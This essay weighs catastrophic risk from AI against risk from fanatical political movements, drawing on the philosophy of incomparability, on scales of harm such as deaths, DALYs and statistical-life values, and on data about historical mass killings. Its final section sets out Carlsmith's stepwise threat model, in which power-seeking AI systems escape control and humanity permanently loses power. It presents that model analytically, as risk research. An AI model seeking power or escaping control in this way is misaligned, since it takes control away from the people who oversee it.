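Some dangers can be ranked even though they differ in kind. Human extinction caused by AI would plainly be worse than members of a political group spending a week insulting a journalist online. Conversely, the Khmer Rouge did more harm in Cambodia than a chatbot does when it invents the title of a book.

An AI disaster that killed a billion people on another continent and left the journalist unharmed would plainly be worse than the campaign. Extinction would kill the journalist too, and so include whatever was bad about the campaign, but that can't be the only reason it is worse.

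Chang argues that even if two values are incomparable in the abstract, a "notable" instance of one will usually be comparable with a "nominal" instance of the other. The happiness of achieving a lifelong goal, for example, adds more to a life than the pleasure of a lukewarm cup of coffee. Comparing happiness with the pleasure of food in general is much harder. Chang imagines God doing it by taking every possible instance of each, comparing their contributions to someone's life in every possible world, and combining the results by a rule that nobody knows.

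A donor with ten million dollars does not need to know whether AI in general is worse than political movements in general. The money will go to particular programmes against particular risks, and the donor can often rank those without comparing the two categories as wholes.

### When neither danger seems greater

The hard cases are those in which both harms are serious. The best-known argument about them starts with another of Raz's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. It is tempting to conclude that they are equally good. The small-improvement argument is meant to rule that out:

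1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career, say with a little more pay, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the original careers had been equally good, the improved legal career would have been better than the musical one.
5. So the original careers were not equally good, although neither was better.

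If two bags balance exactly on a sensitive scale, adding a spoonful of sugar to one will tip it. The choice between careers is different because the extra pay does not decide it.

The same argument works for dangers, with a small reduction in place of the small improvement. Suppose two risks each have a 1 per cent chance of coming about this century. In the AI disaster, systems that nobody controls cut off power and water across several countries, and 20 million people die before anyone regains control. In the tyranny, a fanatical movement seizes a country of 100 million people, kills 2 million of them and rules the rest by terror for forty years. Many people would hesitate to call either risk greater.

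Now suppose that engineers improve the backup power supplies, reducing the number of people the AI disaster would kill to 19.99 million. If the two risks had been equal, the AI risk would now be the lesser one. But someone who could not choose between them before is unlikely to think this change settles the matter. So, for that person, the risks were not equal to begin with.

A person who counts only deaths will reject the argument's first step, because the AI disaster kills ten times as many people as the tyranny. The argument has force for people who think forty years of terror also matters and who have no fixed rate for weighing it against deaths.

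### Five explanations of the hard cases

Raz concluded that options like the two careers are incomparable. On his view, neither the AI disaster nor the tyranny is worse, they are not equally bad, and no other comparison holds between them.

The main objection is Chang's chaining argument. The tyranny could be made slightly milder, one change at a time, by taking a day off its rule or sparing one of its victims. After enough changes, it would be a failed coup that lasts an afternoon and injures three people, which is plainly less bad than the AI disaster. Chang thinks that no single change this small could make two comparable things incomparable. If she is right, the original tyranny is also comparable with the AI disaster.

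Critics suspect that the chaining argument is fallacious, and the philosopher Luke Elson has questioned whether it is a version of the ancient puzzle of the heap. In that puzzle, removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. Because of this doubt, the argument does not refute Raz, but he still has to explain where along the chain comparison stops being possible.

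#### Parity

Chang's alternative is parity, a fourth relation in which two things are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. Mozart and Michelangelo may be on a par in creativity. To show that people could have overlooked such a relation, she imagines someone who knows only "better" and "worse". This person has no idea of equality and so would call two identical bowls of ice cream incomparable. Chang thinks people who recognise only better, worse and equal make a similar mistake when they call things that are on a par incomparable.

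Wlodek Rabinowicz, another philosopher, considers two things on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either one to the other. If the AI disaster and the tyranny are on a par, two ministers could rank them in opposite orders without either making a mistake. Some rankings would still be unacceptable. If the AI disaster killed only twenty people, both would have to put the tyranny first.

The strongest objection to parity is that we may not need a new relation to explain the hard cases. We already accept that many words are vague, and that vagueness may be enough to explain them.

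#### Vagueness

In a chapter in Andersson and Herlitz, John Broome defends that simpler account. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. The reds are definitely redder than the orange, and the purples are definitely less red. For some colours in between, the meaning of "redder" does not settle whether they are redder than the orange, and it may not settle this for a slightly redder shade either. Broome thinks "better" works in the same way. On his view, one of the usual relations holds between the AI disaster and the tyranny, but it is indeterminate which.

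Broome has had to give up part of his case. He once relied on the principle that if it is definitely false that X is redder than Y, but not definitely false that Y is redder than X, then Y is redder. He now accepts a counterexample from Elson, who prefers to holiday in large countries but does not care how large they are. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies both that France is definitely better than Ireland, and so definitely large, and that France is definitely worse than China, and so definitely not large.

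Broome's argument from degrees is better. The case for calling an AI disaster worse than the tyranny is stronger if the disaster kills 25 million people than if it kills 15 million, even if neither comparison is clear. Vagueness explains this easily, because more of the reasonable ways to make "worse" precise would rank the larger disaster as worse than the tyranny. Parity doesn't explain it as easily, since on that view the tyranny is on a par with both disasters.

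Chang replies, in the same book, that people can end a dispute about a vague word by choosing a definition, but cannot resolve a hard case that way. Deciding that a man with 500 hairs counts as bald settles whether he is bald, but deciding that banking is a better career than interior design leaves open which career is better. Some defenders of the vagueness view attribute this difference to the anxiety of a big decision. Chang answers with an example in which hardly anything depends on the choice. A teacher who arbitrarily decides that one small child's finger painting is more beautiful than another's very different one has not settled which is more beautiful.

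This objection fits the AI disaster and the tyranny well. An official could rule that a year of life under terror counts as one-fiftieth of a death, and every form would then produce an answer. People would still ask whether the fraction was right, and that is not a question about the meaning of a word.

#### Ignorance

A simpler possibility is that one danger is worse, or the two are exactly equal, and people do not know which. This is true of many real comparisons between AI and political movements, because nobody knows what either will do. But the imaginary case specifies the deaths, the years of rule and the probabilities, so ignorance of these cannot explain the hesitation. People would have to be missing a fact about value, such as the exact number of deaths at which the AI disaster becomes worse than the tyranny. If that number were 17,304,226, nobody could learn it from an experiment,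 a historical record or an expert. Andersson and Herlitz similarly argue that more study will not show whether music is a higher art than sculpture. A defender of the ignorance view can answer that moral facts may be hard to discover, but must then explain why anyone should believe in one so precise.

#### Complete comparability

In *The Case for Comparability* (2023), Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argued that everything is comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them among those who think that the concepts involved, or ordinary language, rule out incomparability. One way to argue for this is to treat it as a fact of logic that, for any adjective F that allows comparison, one of any two things is at least as F as the other. If that holds for "tall" and "heavy", it should hold for "dangerous" too. The AI disaster would then be at least as dangerous as the tyranny, or the tyranny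 at least as dangerous as the AI disaster, and true incomparability and parity would both be impossible.

Chang would deny that evaluative words must follow the pattern of "tall" and "heavy". The badness of a tyranny, unlike length, depends on several very different things. It would also be surprising if grammar could settle so much about value. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that some order exists, not what the order is, so its defenders still need vagueness or ignorance to explain why the AI disaster and the tyranny are so hard to rank.

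The evidence does not establish which explanation is correct. True incomparability looks the least likely for the imaginary case, because a large enough change in either danger produces an obvious ranking. Vagueness and parity both fit that pattern, and both allow for a wide range of cases in which no ranking is clearly right.

### Could extinction outrank everything else?

Some people see no difficulty in comparing extinction with other harms, because they think it is worse than any amount of any of them. James Griffin described two relations of this kind. One value trumps another if any amount of the first outranks any amount of the second. Two values are discontinuous if only *enough* of the first outranks any amount of the second. Chang illustrates both with limbs and chocolate. If the use of one's limbs trumps eating chocolate, no amount of chocolate could make up for losing the use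 of a little finger. If the two are discontinuous, a vast amount of chocolate might make up for the finger, but no amount could make up for a loss above a certain threshold, perhaps the use of a big toe.

These relations are very strict rankings, although Griffin called them forms of incommensurability. If extinction trumped all other harms, the objection that dangers of different kinds can't be ranked would fail for any comparison between extinction and another harm.

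Trumping is hard to believe because the chance of extinction can change by tiny amounts. Hardly anyone who fears extinction thinks a government should accept a certain genocide to lower the risk by one in a trillion, or close its schools and hospitals if the money saved could lower it by that much again. Yet both conclusions follow if any increase in the risk of extinction outranks every other harm.

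Chang gives a more ordinary reason for doubt. An emergency-room doctor could save more lives by working twenty hours a day than by working sixteen. If she works sixteen and spends some of the rest on good meals, she has not misjudged the value of life. Human life outranks the pleasure of food in most choices, but the doctor is choosing how to live, and a good life needs a balance of many things. A government also has to balance many things, because it must run a country as well as prevent its destruction.

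Discontinuity is more plausible. Many people believe that no number of insulting messages could be as bad as human extinction. The usual challenge is an argument by small steps, like the one Andersson and Herlitz describe for headaches and deaths. It seems worse for a thousand people each to suffer an injury slightly less bad than death than for one person to die, and worse still for a million people each to suffer something slightly milder. If this holds at every step, some enormous number of headaches is worse than a death. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to find a step at which no number of the slightly milder harms outweighs the slightly worse one, and it is difficult to say where that step would be. Parity offers a less drastic reply. At some step, the milder harm to more people might be neither better nor worse than the harm before it, which would break the chain of "worse".

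One outcome can be worse than any number of instances of another, even if a small chance of it is less bad than a single instance. Suppose extinction has a badness of 1,000. The first abusive campaign has a badness of 5, and each further campaign adds half as much as the one before (5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on). The total never reaches 10, so extinction is worse than any number of campaigns. But a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction has an expected badness of only 1, which is less than that of the first campaign. These rankings are consistent, but they require the hundredth campaign to count for almost nothing, even though its victim suffers as much as the first victim did. If every campaign counted for 5, two hundred would be as bad as extinction, so extinction would no longer be worse than any number of campaigns.

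If extinction and permanent worldwide tyranny both outrank all lesser harms, that ranking does not settle which of the two is worse, and this is where people like Thiel disagree with those who put AI first. If extinction alone outranks everything, it must be worse than any possible regime, including one that tortures billions of people for a million years. Many people would prefer extinction to that. So either catastrophe may outrank every minor harm, but neither has a good claim to always outrank the other.

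### When probabilities settle the order

One risk can be clearly greater than another even when the harms are hard to compare, because their probabilities count too. Suppose reasonable people disagree about the AI disaster and the tyranny, but only within limits. At one extreme they think the AI disaster is five times as bad as the tyranny, and at the other they think it is a fifth as bad. Multiplying badness by probability then gives these results:

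| Chance of the AI disaster | Chance of the tyranny | Greater risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | The tyranny, on every view within the limits |
| 1% | 2% | Depends on the view |
| 1% | 0.1% | The AI disaster, on every view within the limits |

In the first row, even someone who thinks the AI disaster is five times as bad must rank the tyranny as the greater risk, because it is ten times as likely. In general, the probabilities determine the order when they differ by a larger factor than people's judgments of the harms. If those judgments differ by a factor of a thousand, the probabilities must differ by more than that, and someone who thinks that one harm trumps the other would not accept any difference as large enough.

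A ranking can go wrong if it avoids the disagreement by leaving out whatever is hard to compare. A minister might, for example, rank the two dangers by deaths alone, on the grounds that nobody can agree about freedom. Katie Steele shows in Andersson and Herlitz why such a ranking can go wrong, using the example of a government that can either do nothing about climate change or pay for geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate. She scores each option for the present generation and for the next, and averages the two scores.

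Doing nothing scores 0 for the present generation and −50 for the next, an average of −25. Geoengineering scores −100 for the present generation because it is expensive. For the next generation it might score −500 or +40, and the government cannot choose between these estimates. Geoengineering therefore averages −300 or −30, and doing nothing is better on both estimates. But if the hopeful estimate is +60 instead of +40, geoengineering averages −20 on that estimate, which is better than doing nothing. The scores for the present generation have not changed, but they no longer settle which option is better. A minister who compares dangers only by deaths takes the same risk as someone who looks only at the present generation, and will rank the dangers correctly only if the harm to freedom is too small to reverse the order.

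#### A puzzle about equal chances

Probabilities can also settle a choice in a more surprising way, as Caspar Hare first noticed. Suppose a government must choose between two policies, and that a fair coin will decide which disaster follows. Policy X makes each disaster slightly milder, but the coin works in opposite directions for the two policies:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy X | Milder AI disaster | Milder tyranny |
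| Policy Y | Tyranny | AI disaster |

If the coin lands heads, the government cannot say that X turned out better, because a slightly milder AI disaster is still hard to compare with the tyranny. The same is true if it lands tails. Some philosophers conclude that the government may choose either policy, because it knows in advance that once it learns how the coin landed, it will have no reason to prefer X.

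Rabinowicz argues that X is better by comparing both policies with a third, Z, which leads to the AI disaster on heads and the tyranny on tails. X is better than Z because it produces a milder version of the same disaster whichever way the coin lands. Z and Y are equally good because they offer the same two disasters with the same even chances. X is therefore better than Y.

He supports this by looking at each reasonable ranking of the disasters. Someone who thinks the AI disaster is worse will order the four outcomes, from least bad to worst, as milder tyranny, tyranny, milder AI disaster, AI disaster. On heads, X leads to the milder AI disaster and Y to the tyranny, so X is slightly worse. On tails, X leads to the milder tyranny and Y to the AI disaster, so X is better by a larger margin. Since heads and tails are equally likely, X is better overall. Someone who thinks the tyranny is worse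 gets the same result with heads and tails reversed. Everyone with a reasonable ranking therefore prefers X, even though they disagree about which disaster is worse. Rabinowicz has the stronger argument, because knowing that the outcomes will be hard to compare after the toss is no reason to ignore a definite advantage before it.

The result depends on the chances being nearly even. Suppose that each milder disaster is 1 point less bad than the full version, and that some people think the full AI disaster is 10 points worse than the full tyranny while others think the reverse. For those who think the AI disaster is worse, X is 9 points worse on heads and 11 points better on tails, so they prefer X only if the chance of heads is below 55 per cent. Those who think the tyranny is worse prefer X only if that chance is above 45 per cent. Both groups therefore prefer X only between 45 and 55 per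 cent, and outside that range they rank the policies in opposite orders.

Rabinowicz's defence also assumes that it is reasonable to rank the disasters either way, as parity allows. He considers a harder example in which someone's mother or father will die in great pain. It may be wrong to prefer either death, and also wrong to be indifferent. If so, the outcomes are truly incomparable, and his argument from reasonable rankings no longer applies. It still seems that swapping two outcomes between heads and tails should make no difference, and also that policies with incomparable results on every toss must themselves be incomparable. They cannot both be right, and Rabinowicz says he does not know how to resolve the paradox.

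Even if extinction and permanent tyranny are incomparable in this strict way, some policies are still clearly better than others. Suppose one programme would leave a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 3 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. A second would prevent some of those catastrophes and cause no new ones, reducing the chances to 1 and 2 per cent. The second is better because, whenever the results differ, it leads to safety instead of catastrophe. A government can know this without deciding whether extinction or tyranny is worse.

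## What scale of harm could cover both?

Most programmes reduce one danger and leave the other alone, so a donor choosing between them has to estimate the harm from both dangers in the same unit. The usual units are deaths, years of healthy life lost, money, and the share of humanity's future that a catastrophe would destroy. The formula for expected loss works with any of them.

### Deaths

Suppose danger A, an AI that escapes control, has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people. Danger B, a fanatical movement that starts a world war, has a 50 per cent chance of killing 200 million. Expected deaths are 80 million from A (0.01 × 8 billion) and 100 million from B (0.5 × 200 million), so B ranks first.

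Deaths are a good unit for massacres and for AI disasters that kill, because a death is fairly clear to identify and people of almost every creed regard it as a loss. But a death count leaves out what happens to survivors, and a gradual loss of human influence to AI might kill nobody. Althaus et al.'s *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives a political example, North Korea. The regime has caused "only" a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, yet most of its 26 million people are extremely poor and nearly half are malnourished. The state restricts their movement and access to information, and it runs prison camps where torture and summary execution are routine. South Koreans, whose country split from the North in the mid-twentieth century, are more than 20 times richer and far freer.

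Althaus and co-authors count deaths anyway, because in poorly documented periods deaths are much easier to estimate than changes in survivors' quality of life. That is a fair reason for past atrocities but a weaker one for future regimes, since a government with good enough surveillance might hardly need to kill anyone.

### Healthy life-years

Health economists combine death and illness in a single number. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main versions. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, measures health gained. A year in perfect health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year of illness usually falls in between. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures health lost. To calculate it, economists multiply the years people live with an illness by a weight for its severity, then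 add the years lost to early death. Someone who lives ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 and then dies thirty years early loses 10 × 0.2 + 30 = 32 DALYs.

The weights come from surveys. In one method, the time trade-off, researchers might ask how many years of full health someone would accept in place of ten years with the condition. An answer of eight means each year with the condition is worth 0.8 of a healthy year.

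Counting life-years instead of deaths takes the victims' ages into account. If A's victims would have had 40 more years on average, B still ranks first unless its own victims would have had fewer than 32. Wars kill many young people, so B would probably stay first.

The standard weights measure health, so a healthy North Korean who is not allowed to leave the district scores as well as a healthy South Korean. But researchers could extend the method by asking how many years in a free country someone would accept in place of ten under the regime. Suppose the answer is nine, which gives each year of oppression a weight of 0.1, equivalent to losing a tenth of a year of life. Thirty years of rule over 26 million people would then equal a loss of 78 million life-years. If the regime also killed 300,000 people who each had 40 years left, the killings would add 12 million. On these invented figures,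 the oppression does more than six times as much harm as the killings, and it would still do more harm at any weight above about 0.015.

The right weight for a loss of democracy would be hard to find. Loriente (2025), in *Democracy Does Cause Happiness*, used surveys from more than 110 countries and found that living under democracy raises people's satisfaction with life. Such data could supply a weight. But democracy also improved income and health, so a researcher would have to avoid counting a harm such as malnutrition twice, once as poor health and once as lower life satisfaction.

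People also adapt to bad conditions. Schroeder, in *Value choices in summary measures of population health*, imagines a gifted violinist who loses some hearing, gives up on a solo career and comes to want only a place in a regional orchestra. If she now says she is content, that may not mean she has lost little. The same doubt applies to people who have heard only propaganda since childhood. A researcher who takes their answers at face value may underestimate the harm of tyranny, but overruling them means relying on personal judgement.

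Small decisions about weights can have large effects. According to *The Lancet Global Health Commission on Global Eye Health*, the weight for blindness fell from 0.600 in a 1994 study to 0.195 in the Global Burden of Disease study of 2010, and the apparent importance of cataracts fell with it. The weight fell because researchers had switched from measuring loss of wellbeing to measuring loss of health, and had changed how they asked and whom they asked.

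Torture is another problem because a DALY weight cannot exceed 1, so a year of torture can never count for more than a year of being dead. Some QALY surveys do allow states worse than death, but Parra (2025) argues in *How much should we value averting a Day Lived in Extreme Suffering* that both measures, as currently used, are largely insensitive to extreme suffering. This matters most for fanatical movements, some of which want their enemies to suffer.

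### Money

Governments often express the value of safety in money so that they can compare it with its cost. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. They estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by observing what people pay for bicycle helmets and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work.

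Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use this method to assess a package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and reason as follows:

1. The package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points.
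2. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit might come only after ten years, Shulman and Thornley discount it by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion.

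The benefits exceed the costs even on these cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the costs. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the ratio is over 20.

The weakest number is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by saying that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. This claim is modest, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. The result also applies to the whole package, and AI work is only a small part of the package's cost.

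Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers only AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's economic output per person. In most versions of Jones's model, this justifies spending at least 1 per cent of national output each year on reducing AI's existential risk, even with no value placed on future generations.

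In the reply *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) points out that Jones assumes extinction is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. American spending on asteroid defence suggests that governments do not act on this assumption. That spending implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the benchmark Chevalier takes from Jones. People may care less about extinction than the sum of the deaths implies, or they may be bad at judging tiny probabilities.

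Tyranny hardly appears in these calculations. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and no regime has done that. Their main calculation also counts only American lives, so a genocide on another continent would add nothing to it. They include other values through "altruistic willingness to pay", the amount citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild, the government could justifiably spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

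If a government asked the same question about preventing tyranny, the answer would depend on the sympathies of the people it asked, who might not include the regime's future victims. A movement's supporters could also offer money to see it win, and the method gives no obvious reason to ignore their offers.

Other economists have tried to put a price on liberty. In *Optimal Bail and the Value of Freedom*, Abrams and Rohlfs (2011) used a bail experiment in Philadelphia to estimate that a typical defendant would pay roughly $1,000 for 90 days of freedom, or about $4,000 for a year. A life valued at $10 million with 40 years left works out at $250,000 a year, so a year out of jail would be worth less than 2 per cent of a year of life. Few people would accept that, and the low estimate more likely reflects how little money many defendants had.

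For *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, Adsera, Arenas and Boix (2026) asked people in eight countries to choose between pairs of imaginary societies. The societies differed at random in the respondent's own income, public safety, free elections and several other features, so the choices showed how much extra income would make up for losing any of the others. The average American would give up free elections only for a raise of twice the country's average income, while the average respondent in urban China would do so for a raise of a quarter of the average income there. In an earlier study of Brazil, France and the United States, *Estimating the value of democracy*, Adsera (2023) found that people's incomes would have to at least triple to make up for losing free elections.

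People in all eight countries put a roughly similar value on safety, so money may be a workable scale for violence, but it works less well for political freedom. Taken literally, the prices imply that abolishing elections would do eight times as much harm in the United States as in China, relative to local incomes. An official could accept this out of respect for what people say they want. But Chinese respondents live under a government that censors criticism of itself, which may partly explain their low price.

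### The share of humanity's future

The scales so far mostly concern people who are alive now. Many people who study existential risk instead measure a catastrophe by how much of the value of humanity's whole future it would destroy. Extinction would destroy all of it, and a permanent tyranny that made life half as good as it could have been would destroy half. A tyranny that made life worse than never existing would do more harm than extinction. A disaster from which humanity fully recovered would barely count on this scale, even if it killed 200 million people.

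*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites a low estimate of 10 million billion future people if humanity stays on Earth, and much larger estimates that include computer-simulated minds across the universe. Even on the low estimate, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million counts for as much as saving 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive.

Counting future lives can change the ranking of A and B. If extinction also prevents 2 billion future lives, only about fifteen years of births at present rates, A's expected loss rises to 100 million lives and equals B's, assuming that the population recovers after B. If extinction prevents more than that, A ranks first.

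Counting oppression can restore the original ranking. Suppose A would prevent 4 billion future lives, while B's movement would also rule a billion survivors for 40 years. If we count each year a person lives under its rule as a tenth of a year lost, the oppression amounts to 4 billion lost life-years, the same as the deaths of 100 million people who each had 40 years left to live.

| What counts | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Ranks first |
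|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 80 million | 100 million | B |
| Deaths and 4 billion future lives | 120 million | 100 million | A |
| The same, plus oppression | 120 million | 150 million | B |
| The same, but with 100 billion future lives | 1.08 billion | 150 million | A |

In the last row, B would stay behind even if a year under the movement were as bad as a year of being dead. B could overtake A if the movement might rule forever. Suppose that the movement, if it wins, has a 5 per cent chance of never losing power, and that permanent rule would destroy half the value of the future. B's expected loss is then 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1.25 per cent of the future, against 1 per cent for A, so B ranks first however large the future is. Compared with losses on this scale, 40 years of terror hardly affect the ranking, which depends mainly on the chance that the regime never ends.

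### Whose values are in the scale?

Cremer and Kemp object that defining existential risk by lost value ties the whole subject to one group's idea of what is valuable. They call this group's outlook the techno-utopian approach, which combines the hope that technology will turn humans into something better, the aim of creating as much total wellbeing as possible, and the belief that the far future matters most. Nick Bostrom's typology of existential risks, for example, includes failing to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature. A fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would therefore belong in the same category as extinction by nuclear war, a classification Cremer and Kemp suspect few people would accept.

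Toby Ord defines existential risk in terms of humanity's "potential" and leaves people to work out what that is once they are safe. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can protect this potential without first deciding which futures would waste it. Their objection is especially strong for political movements. Fanatics expect their victory to perfect the world, so we have to reject that view before we can count their regime as a loss of potential.

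Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of what causes catastrophes from the ethics of which societies are good. This works for extinction, which most people want to avoid. It helps less in comparing extinction with tyranny, because much of what is bad about tyranny would fall on the ethical side. Their other suggestion, to start with a list of dystopias that most moral views reject, is more useful here. The list would probably include permanent rule by terror but not a slow decline in churchgoing.

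The main reply to the objection is that every scale embodies values. A plain death count gives no weight to freedom and treats a child's death as no worse than a 90-year-old's. Schroeder finds at least eight value choices in the DALY, which many people take for a neutral measure of health. One is how to compare the death of a 40-year-old woman in Kigali with that of a 40-year-old woman in Paris, where people her age could expect to live longer. The Global Burden of Disease study counted the same number of lost years for both, because its designers thought it unfair to count the death in Kigali for less.

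Cremer and Kemp accept much of this. They write that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, ask researchers to state their assumptions, and credit Bostrom's definition with making its values explicit. Their objection is a good reason not to present lost future value as a neutral scale, but it does not rule out using the scale. A donor can state that unborn people count equally and that there may be 100 billion of them, and anyone who disagrees can change those assumptions and redo the calculation.

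### Does the ranking survive a change of scale?

A donor can test a ranking by recalculating it on every scale a thoughtful person might defend. The ranking of A and B fails this test because the order changes with each row of the table, depending on how much weight the donor gives to freedom and to people not yet born.

Other rankings are harder to overturn. If A's chance were 5 per cent instead of 1, its expected deaths would be 400 million. B would then rank above A only if a year of oppression counted as the loss of more than 0.6 of a year of life, and counting future lives would put A further ahead. A would also stay first on the scale of humanity's future unless the movement, once in power, had more than a 20 per cent chance of ruling for ever, again assuming that permanent rule would destroy half the future's value.

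Agreement between scales is weaker evidence for a ranking if they all leave out the same thing. Deaths, healthy life-years and the value of a statistical life all omit freedom, so a ranking that holds on all three has only slightly stronger support than one that holds on a single scale. Rankings also depend on how dangers are grouped. In the health study that Schroeder examines, lung cancer was the highest-ranked cancer, in 22nd place among causes of lost health, but all cancers together would have come first. Similarly, AI will look worse if accidents, misuse and loss of control are combined into a single entry while fascism, communism and religious fanaticism are listed separately.

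When the ranking depends on the weight given to oppression, the donor can look for the weight at which it changes. In the third row of the table, B ranks first if a year under the movement counts as losing more than 0.04 of a year of life. The donor then has to judge only whether people would give up more than about five months of life to avoid ten years under such a regime, and doesn't need an exact weight. Many people probably would if the regime were like North Korea's.

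## How can their probabilities be compared when only one has a history?

The 1 per cent and 50 per cent chances for dangers A and B were invented to make the arithmetic easy. To estimate a real figure for political movements, people can start by counting how often they have killed very large numbers of people. AI has no such record, so people have to estimate its danger by argument or by asking those who might know.

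### The record of mass killing

For *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and co-authors listed 116 episodes of deliberate mass killing since 1800 with more than 100,000 deaths each. These episodes killed 266 million people in total, 181 million of them (68 per cent) in the ten worst. Althaus and co-authors judged fanaticism to be among the few most important causes in eight of those ten. They attributed the other two, King Leopold's rule in the Congo and the First World War, mainly to greed and great-power rivalry respectively.

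They then sorted the killings by motive and by type of government. According to a footnote, this step covered only events with more than 500,000 deaths, which account for 253 million of the 266 million total. Fanatical actors caused 174 million of the 253 million deaths (69 per cent), and totalitarian regimes caused 153 million (60 per cent), with 138 million belonging to both groups. Non-fanatical actors caused another 40 million. The remaining 39 million or so were in neither motive group, presumably because the motives were mixed or unclear.

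One objection is that the list leaves out most famines. Althaus and co-authors include the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because evidence suggests that Stalin deliberately made it worse, but they exclude the famines of British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the famine after Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million. Adding 30 million for each would bring the total to 313 million. Fanatics would still account for most of the deaths, with 65 per cent if Mao's famine counts as their work and 56 per cent if it does not.

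Another objection is that the data depend on who gets called a fanatic. In 1965 and 1966, Indonesian soldiers and militias killed between 500,000 and 1 million supposed communists, with American encouragement. Colonial governments also killed on a huge scale while thinking of themselves as rational and civilised. A defender of the data can answer that the anti-communist killers were fanatics too, since they saw a struggle between good and evil that justified any means. That may be true, but the category is easy to stretch, because anyone who commits a deliberate massacre has one of the three marks of fanaticism, readiness to use violence, and with hindsight a historian can usually find hatred as well.

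The category is not completely circular, because Althaus and co-authors could have classed the Congo and the First World War as fanatical and did not. Still, they sorted the events themselves and say they are not historians. It would be better to have several historians sort the events without knowing the purpose of the count. The main finding would probably hold, since the Second World War, the Taiping Rebellion and the regimes of Stalin and Mao together killed well over 100 million people, and few historians would deny that ideology played a large part in all four.

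A donor worried about one particular movement also can't use the list to estimate how often movements lead to catastrophe, because it records only catastrophes and leaves out the many angry sects and parties that never killed anyone.

### Why the worst case is hard to read from the record

The death tolls are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events cause most of the deaths. The same list made in 1900 would have had the Taiping Rebellion at the top, with more than 20 million deaths. By 1945, the Second World War had killed more than twice as many.

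To estimate the chance of an event worse than any on the list, we have to assume how quickly events become rarer as their death tolls rise. If each tenfold rise makes events five times rarer, we would expect about 23 of the 116 events above 100,000 deaths to exceed 1 million, about five to exceed 10 million, and so on. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed factor of five.

| Each tenfold rise in deaths makes events | Expected events above 100 million deaths since 1800 | Expected events above 1 billion deaths per century |
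|---|---|---|
| 4 times rarer | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| 5 times rarer | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| 6 times rarer | 0.5 | 0.04 |

The middle row fits the known total for the ten worst events fairly well, but 116 events are too few to firmly rule out the other two rows. The chance of a billion deaths in a century could be about 4 per cent or nearly 20 per cent, depending on which row is used. Both figures also assume that the pattern continues beyond the largest event so far, which nobody can check.

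Conditions have also changed, so an average since 1800 may misstate the present danger. In the early 1940s, Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Imperial Japan ruled much of the world. Althaus and co-authors now count only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), with about 2 per cent of the world's people and 0.5 per cent of its output. The average may therefore be too high. But it could also be too low, because neither the Taiping rebels nor Hitler had nuclear weapons.

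### How people estimate AI risk without a record

One method is to break the path to disaster into steps and multiply. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who asked what would have to happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

1. It becomes feasible to build very capable AI systems that make and follow plans (65 per cent).
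2. People have strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. Systems that stay under control are much harder to build than ones that are attractive to use but do not (40 per cent).
4. Some of the systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65 per cent).
5. The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

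Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 per cent, and Carlsmith later raised the figure to more than 10. The method can underestimate the risk if people forget how much the early steps should raise the probability of the later ones, or if disaster could arrive by a route not on the list.

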